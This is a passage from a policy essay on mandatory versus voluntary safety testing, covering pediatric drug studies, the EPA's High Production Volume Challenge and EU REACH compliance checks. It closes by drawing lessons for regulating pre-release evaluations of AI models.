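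This rule matters because many trial results are bad or inconclusive. FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021* lists 77 label changes under the reward from 2007 to 2021, and 39 of them recorded that safety and effectiveness in children were not established. Companies had used almost the same words in 1994 for drugs they had not studied in children, but after a trial the words alert doctors that the drug was studied and the evidence was insufficient.

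How much a trial could reveal depended on its design. The Institute of Medicine describes an analysis of blood-pressure trials in children, in which the successful trials compared widely separated doses and the failed ones used doses so close together that they overlapped. Companies could collect the reward for either kind of trial. The institute's committee judged that most of the requests it reviewed had a reasonable chance of producing useful information, and found that the requests had become more specific over time. Nobody has made a similar judgement about the recent required studies as a group. McGonigle and colleagues could not assess the rigour of those studies because the public record lacks the details.

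Completed studies usually change labels, but slowly. Of the 117 drugs with required studies due by the end of 2024, 64 had information about children from those studies on their labels. Approvals for children took an average of 5.7 years to appear on labels, while findings that a drug was unsafe or did not work took 8.3 years. The second group included only seven drugs, so the difference could have several causes, but companies have more to gain from publishing favorable results quickly.

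A new label does not guarantee better treatment either. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants* discusses doctors who use unapproved medicines even when an approved alternative exists, and the steep price rises that followed some approvals. Testing changes little for patients whose hospital cannot afford the tested product.

### What the reward cost

Patients, insurers and the government pay for the reward through six more months of brand-name prices. The same paper on newborns cites a 2018 study by Sinha and colleagues of 141 company-funded trials. The median cost of a drug's trials was $36.4 million. Among the 48 drugs with financial data, the median net return was $176 million, almost five times that cost. Sinha and colleagues suggested that policymakers consider funding the trials directly.

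The payment depends on a drug's sales, not on children's needs. If generic copies would take 80 percent of a drug's sales as soon as they arrived, six more months of protection would be worth 40 percent of a year's sales, before production costs. A drug with sales of $2 billion a year would earn $800 million, and one with sales of $50 million would earn $20 million, which is less than the median cost of the trials. According to *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, an economic study by Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real drugs. Makers of blockbusters were overpaid, and some other companies may have lost money.

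The requirement doesn't impose a comparable direct cost on consumers, but companies have to pay for the studies and may raise prices to recover some of the cost, or develop fewer drugs. Nobody appears to have measured these effects well enough to compare them with the cost of the reward.

The EU combined the two approaches from the start. Since 2007, a company seeking approval for a new medicine has had to agree a plan for children's studies with the EU's medicines regulator, unless the regulator waives the requirement. Completing the plan can earn the company six more months of patent protection, whatever the results. The European Commission reported in 2017 that the regulator had agreed more than 1,000 plans, and that companies had completed 131 by the end of 2016. Many plans were not yet due, so these figures don't give a failure rate. They do suggest that required children's studies take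 many years even when companies can earn a reward for completing them, and that weak American penalties are only part of the problem.

### Chemicals that companies tested voluntarily

For decades, companies sold industrial chemicals with even less testing than children's medicines. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts, at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. It found a full set of basic safety data for only 7 percent of them and none for 43 percent.

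The agency responded with the High Production Volume Challenge, which it designed with the chemical industry and the campaign group Environmental Defense. Companies could "sponsor" a chemical by promising to publish basic data on its short-term and longer-term toxicity, its effects on genes, reproduction and aquatic life, and what happens to it in the environment. They could use existing studies or group similar chemicals, so one test might cover several of them.

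Companies sponsored more than 2,200 of about 2,800 chemicals, some of them through a parallel international programme. That is high coverage for a voluntary scheme, but the companies had reasons beyond goodwill to take part. The EPA had said that it would use its legal powers to require tests on chemicals that nobody sponsored, and the list was public. However, the agency did not issue its first order, covering 17 chemicals, until 2006, so a company that declined to volunteer in 1998 had years before any order could require it to test.

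The Challenge was also modest in scope. It left out chemicals below 450 tonnes a year, and it collected screening data meant to show which chemicals needed more study. A sponsored chemical could complete the programme without a long-term cancer study.

### What the EU required instead

REACH, the EU's chemicals law, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year may sell it only if it registers the substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supplies safety data. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At the lowest tier a company mostly needs basic physical measurements and simple toxicity tests. From 100 tonnes it normally needs a 90-day animal study and a study of effects on unborn young. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, roughly ten times as many as they sponsored in the American programme.

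On paper the requirement has much wider coverage, but a registered substance may still lack the required tests. A computer checks each file for completeness when it arrives. ECHA's staff later examine the scientific content of only some files, in what the agency calls a compliance check. The table gives results for four years. Those for 2016 come from Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), those for 2017 and 2018 from the Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that tracks chemicals policy, and those for 2023 from the news service Chemycal.

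| Year | Compliance checks | Checks that led to a demand for more data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 183 | 168 | 92% |
| 2017 | 222 | 151 | 68% |
| 2018 | 286 | 211 | 74% |
| 2023 | 301 | 251 | 83% |

The most common gaps up to 2017 were in some of the most important tests, including those for harm to unborn young, genetic damage, effects on reproduction and long-term harm to aquatic life.

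These rates do not apply to all files, because ECHA chooses ones that look weak or involve worrying substances. From 2009 to 2024 the agency checked about 15,500 registrations, or 23 percent of the total, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. If three-quarters of those fell short, then at least 17 percent of all registrations did, even if every unchecked one complied. A small random sample each year would give a much better estimate. The German environment agency's study, Umweltbundesamt (2020), also concluded that a relevant part of the files did not meet the legal requirements.

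Companies that sell the same substance normally share one set of data, and those that left this arrangement did especially badly. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 of their files and found almost all of them non-compliant, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025*.

A company that omits a study the law requires has a fairly good chance of going undetected. ECHA checked 23 percent of registrations in 16 years, so an average file had about a 1 in 70 chance of a check in any year. If ECHA finds the gap, it first orders the company to supply the missing study. National governments are responsible for penalties. Much as with deferred children's studies, the company may lose little by waiting, and it can keep selling the substance in the meantime.

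Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, which allows a small comparison with these figures. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from HSE, the country's health and safety regulator, reports 13 completed checks on newly registered substances, six of which led to draft decisions. The failure rate seems lower than in the EU, but 13 files are too few to show why.

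### Tiers, exceptions and animals

The tonnage tiers spare small producers the most expensive tests, but tonnage is only a rough guide to danger. A company selling 5 tonnes a year of a highly toxic substance needs less evidence than one selling 5,000 tonnes of a mild one. The EU partly corrects for this by letting ECHA and governments investigate any substance that worries them. Companies can also leave out a test if existing evidence is strong enough, if people are hardly exposed, or if a similar chemical has already been tested. The last option, called read-across, saves money and reduces animal testing. It also gives companies an argument for not testing, and ECHA must then judge whether the two chemicals are similar enough.

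The European Commission's 2018 review estimated that registration for the first two deadlines cost about €2.5 billion, well above the original forecast. In 2009 the toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida predicted that the law would use 54 million animals, about 20 times the official estimate. Their prediction now looks much too high, partly because companies relied so heavily on existing data and read-across. Knight, Hartung and Rovida estimated in 2023 that completed and continuing studies of general toxicity involved 4.2 million animals. Some of the lower animal use also reflects missing data, because companies skipped some required studies.

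The EU makes companies get ECHA's approval before starting most new animal studies for the higher tiers, to avoid needless tests. ECHA examined 108 such proposals in 2025. This protects animals but adds months to the process, while the substance is already on sale.

REACH has led to action on some chemicals. By 2025 ECHA's list of substances of very high concern had about 250 entries, and companies need special permission to keep using some of them. Regulators knew about many of these dangers before 2007, so it is unclear how many entries resulted from the required tests. According to EU Transition Pathways, ECHA's latest five-year review found that files and hazard classification had improved, but many substances were still waiting for a full evaluation.

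### From product tests to AI evaluations

Toxicologists and drug regulators agree on how to run most of their tests, and a chemical stays the same for decades. Required AI evaluations would lack both advantages, and even with them, companies left out required studies or finished them years late. An average extension of 2.9 years would outlast several generations of AI models, so a law that let developers release a model and test it later would often produce results about a product no longer in use. Evaluations that matter for a release, or for broad use inside the company, need to be done beforehand. Naming risks instead of tests, as the EU's code of practice does, makes the quality of evaluations harder to check, but AI regulators would have far fewer files to read. ECHA has tens of thousands and can read only a fraction, while a handful of frontier developers release perhaps a few dozen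 important models a year. A regulator with enough skilled staff could examine every evaluation report in full and publish the bad results along with the good ones. A reward might still help with risks that no law has listed, but six months of extra protection would mean little to companies whose products are out of date by then.
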